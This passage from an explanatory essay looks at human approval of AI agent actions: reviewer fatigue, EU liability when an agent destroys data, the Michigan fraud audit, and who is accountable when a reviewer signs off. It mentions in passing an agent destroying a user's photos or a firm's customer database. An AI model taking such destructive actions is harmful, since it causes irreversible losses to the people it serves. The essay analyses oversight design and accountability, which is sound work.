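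Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight now falls almost entirely to users, who lack the means to do it well. They want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and organizations to rotate reviewers, train them to recognize fatigue and help them maintain their skills. These measures would raise c as well as d, so they make most sense for the few actions that still need a person after the earlier steps.

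Developers gain when agents finish more work, but they usually don't pay for a customer's lost files. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, will soon change this for some losses. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The text published by the Council of the EU lets individuals claim compensation when a defective product destroys or corrupts their data, but not if they use the data for work. The parent could therefore claim for the photos, but the small firm could not claim under this directive for its customer database.

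The parent would still have to show that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, and they can surely be expected to give vague instructions. A developer could answer that it had warned users to keep backups and that even a good agent sometimes makes mistakes. The directive covers only products that reach the market after the deadline, so no court has settled this yet.

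### Approval for the sake of accountability

Human approval can be worth requiring even when it catches few mistakes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles that a person might play in an automated decision, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, giving reasons to the people affected, protecting their dignity, and being someone whom others can hold responsible. A person whose bank account is frozen, for example, may reasonably want a human to have made that decision. The roles other than correcting errors add a benefit A to the left side of the formula. For a decision that seriously affects someone's life, A alone could be worth more than the reviewer's time.

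Human review can also catch more than it does in coding sessions. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that automatically accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. Review apparently helped a great deal, but it still let many false accusations through.

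The reviewer risks taking the blame for a system that somebody else designed. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The crew had been confused about which station was steering, partly because the notice that showed this was in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on other destroyers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a failure they lacked the power or information to prevent.

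The book argues that approval doesn't transfer legal responsibility either. Under EU data protection law, the bank remains accountable for the frozen accounts, and a record showing that a reviewer approved everything is evidence that the bank designed its oversight badly. No court has yet divided responsibility between a company that uses an agent and the person who reviews its actions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) proposes that the law should consider what an arrangement actually allows the reviewer to do, so that it doesn't scapegoat people who could not have prevented the harm.

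Reviewers seem to feel less responsible when they have little choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten emergencies. When the drone crashed, people who had been limited to one response by the software felt less morally responsible than those who could choose among six. An approval button may have a similar effect if the reviewer has no practical way to reject the action.

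Nicolas Spatola warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that human review is becoming the default answer in American policy on government use of AI. Requiring a person to approve each decision achieves little unless that person has the time, information and authority to refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that an agent should resume a consequential action only after someone has made an explicit decision and the system has recorded it. If a bank can't meet these conditions for all 300 proposals its reviewer receives each day, it could meet them for the ten most serious and name the manager who chose the agent's permissions as responsible for the other 290.
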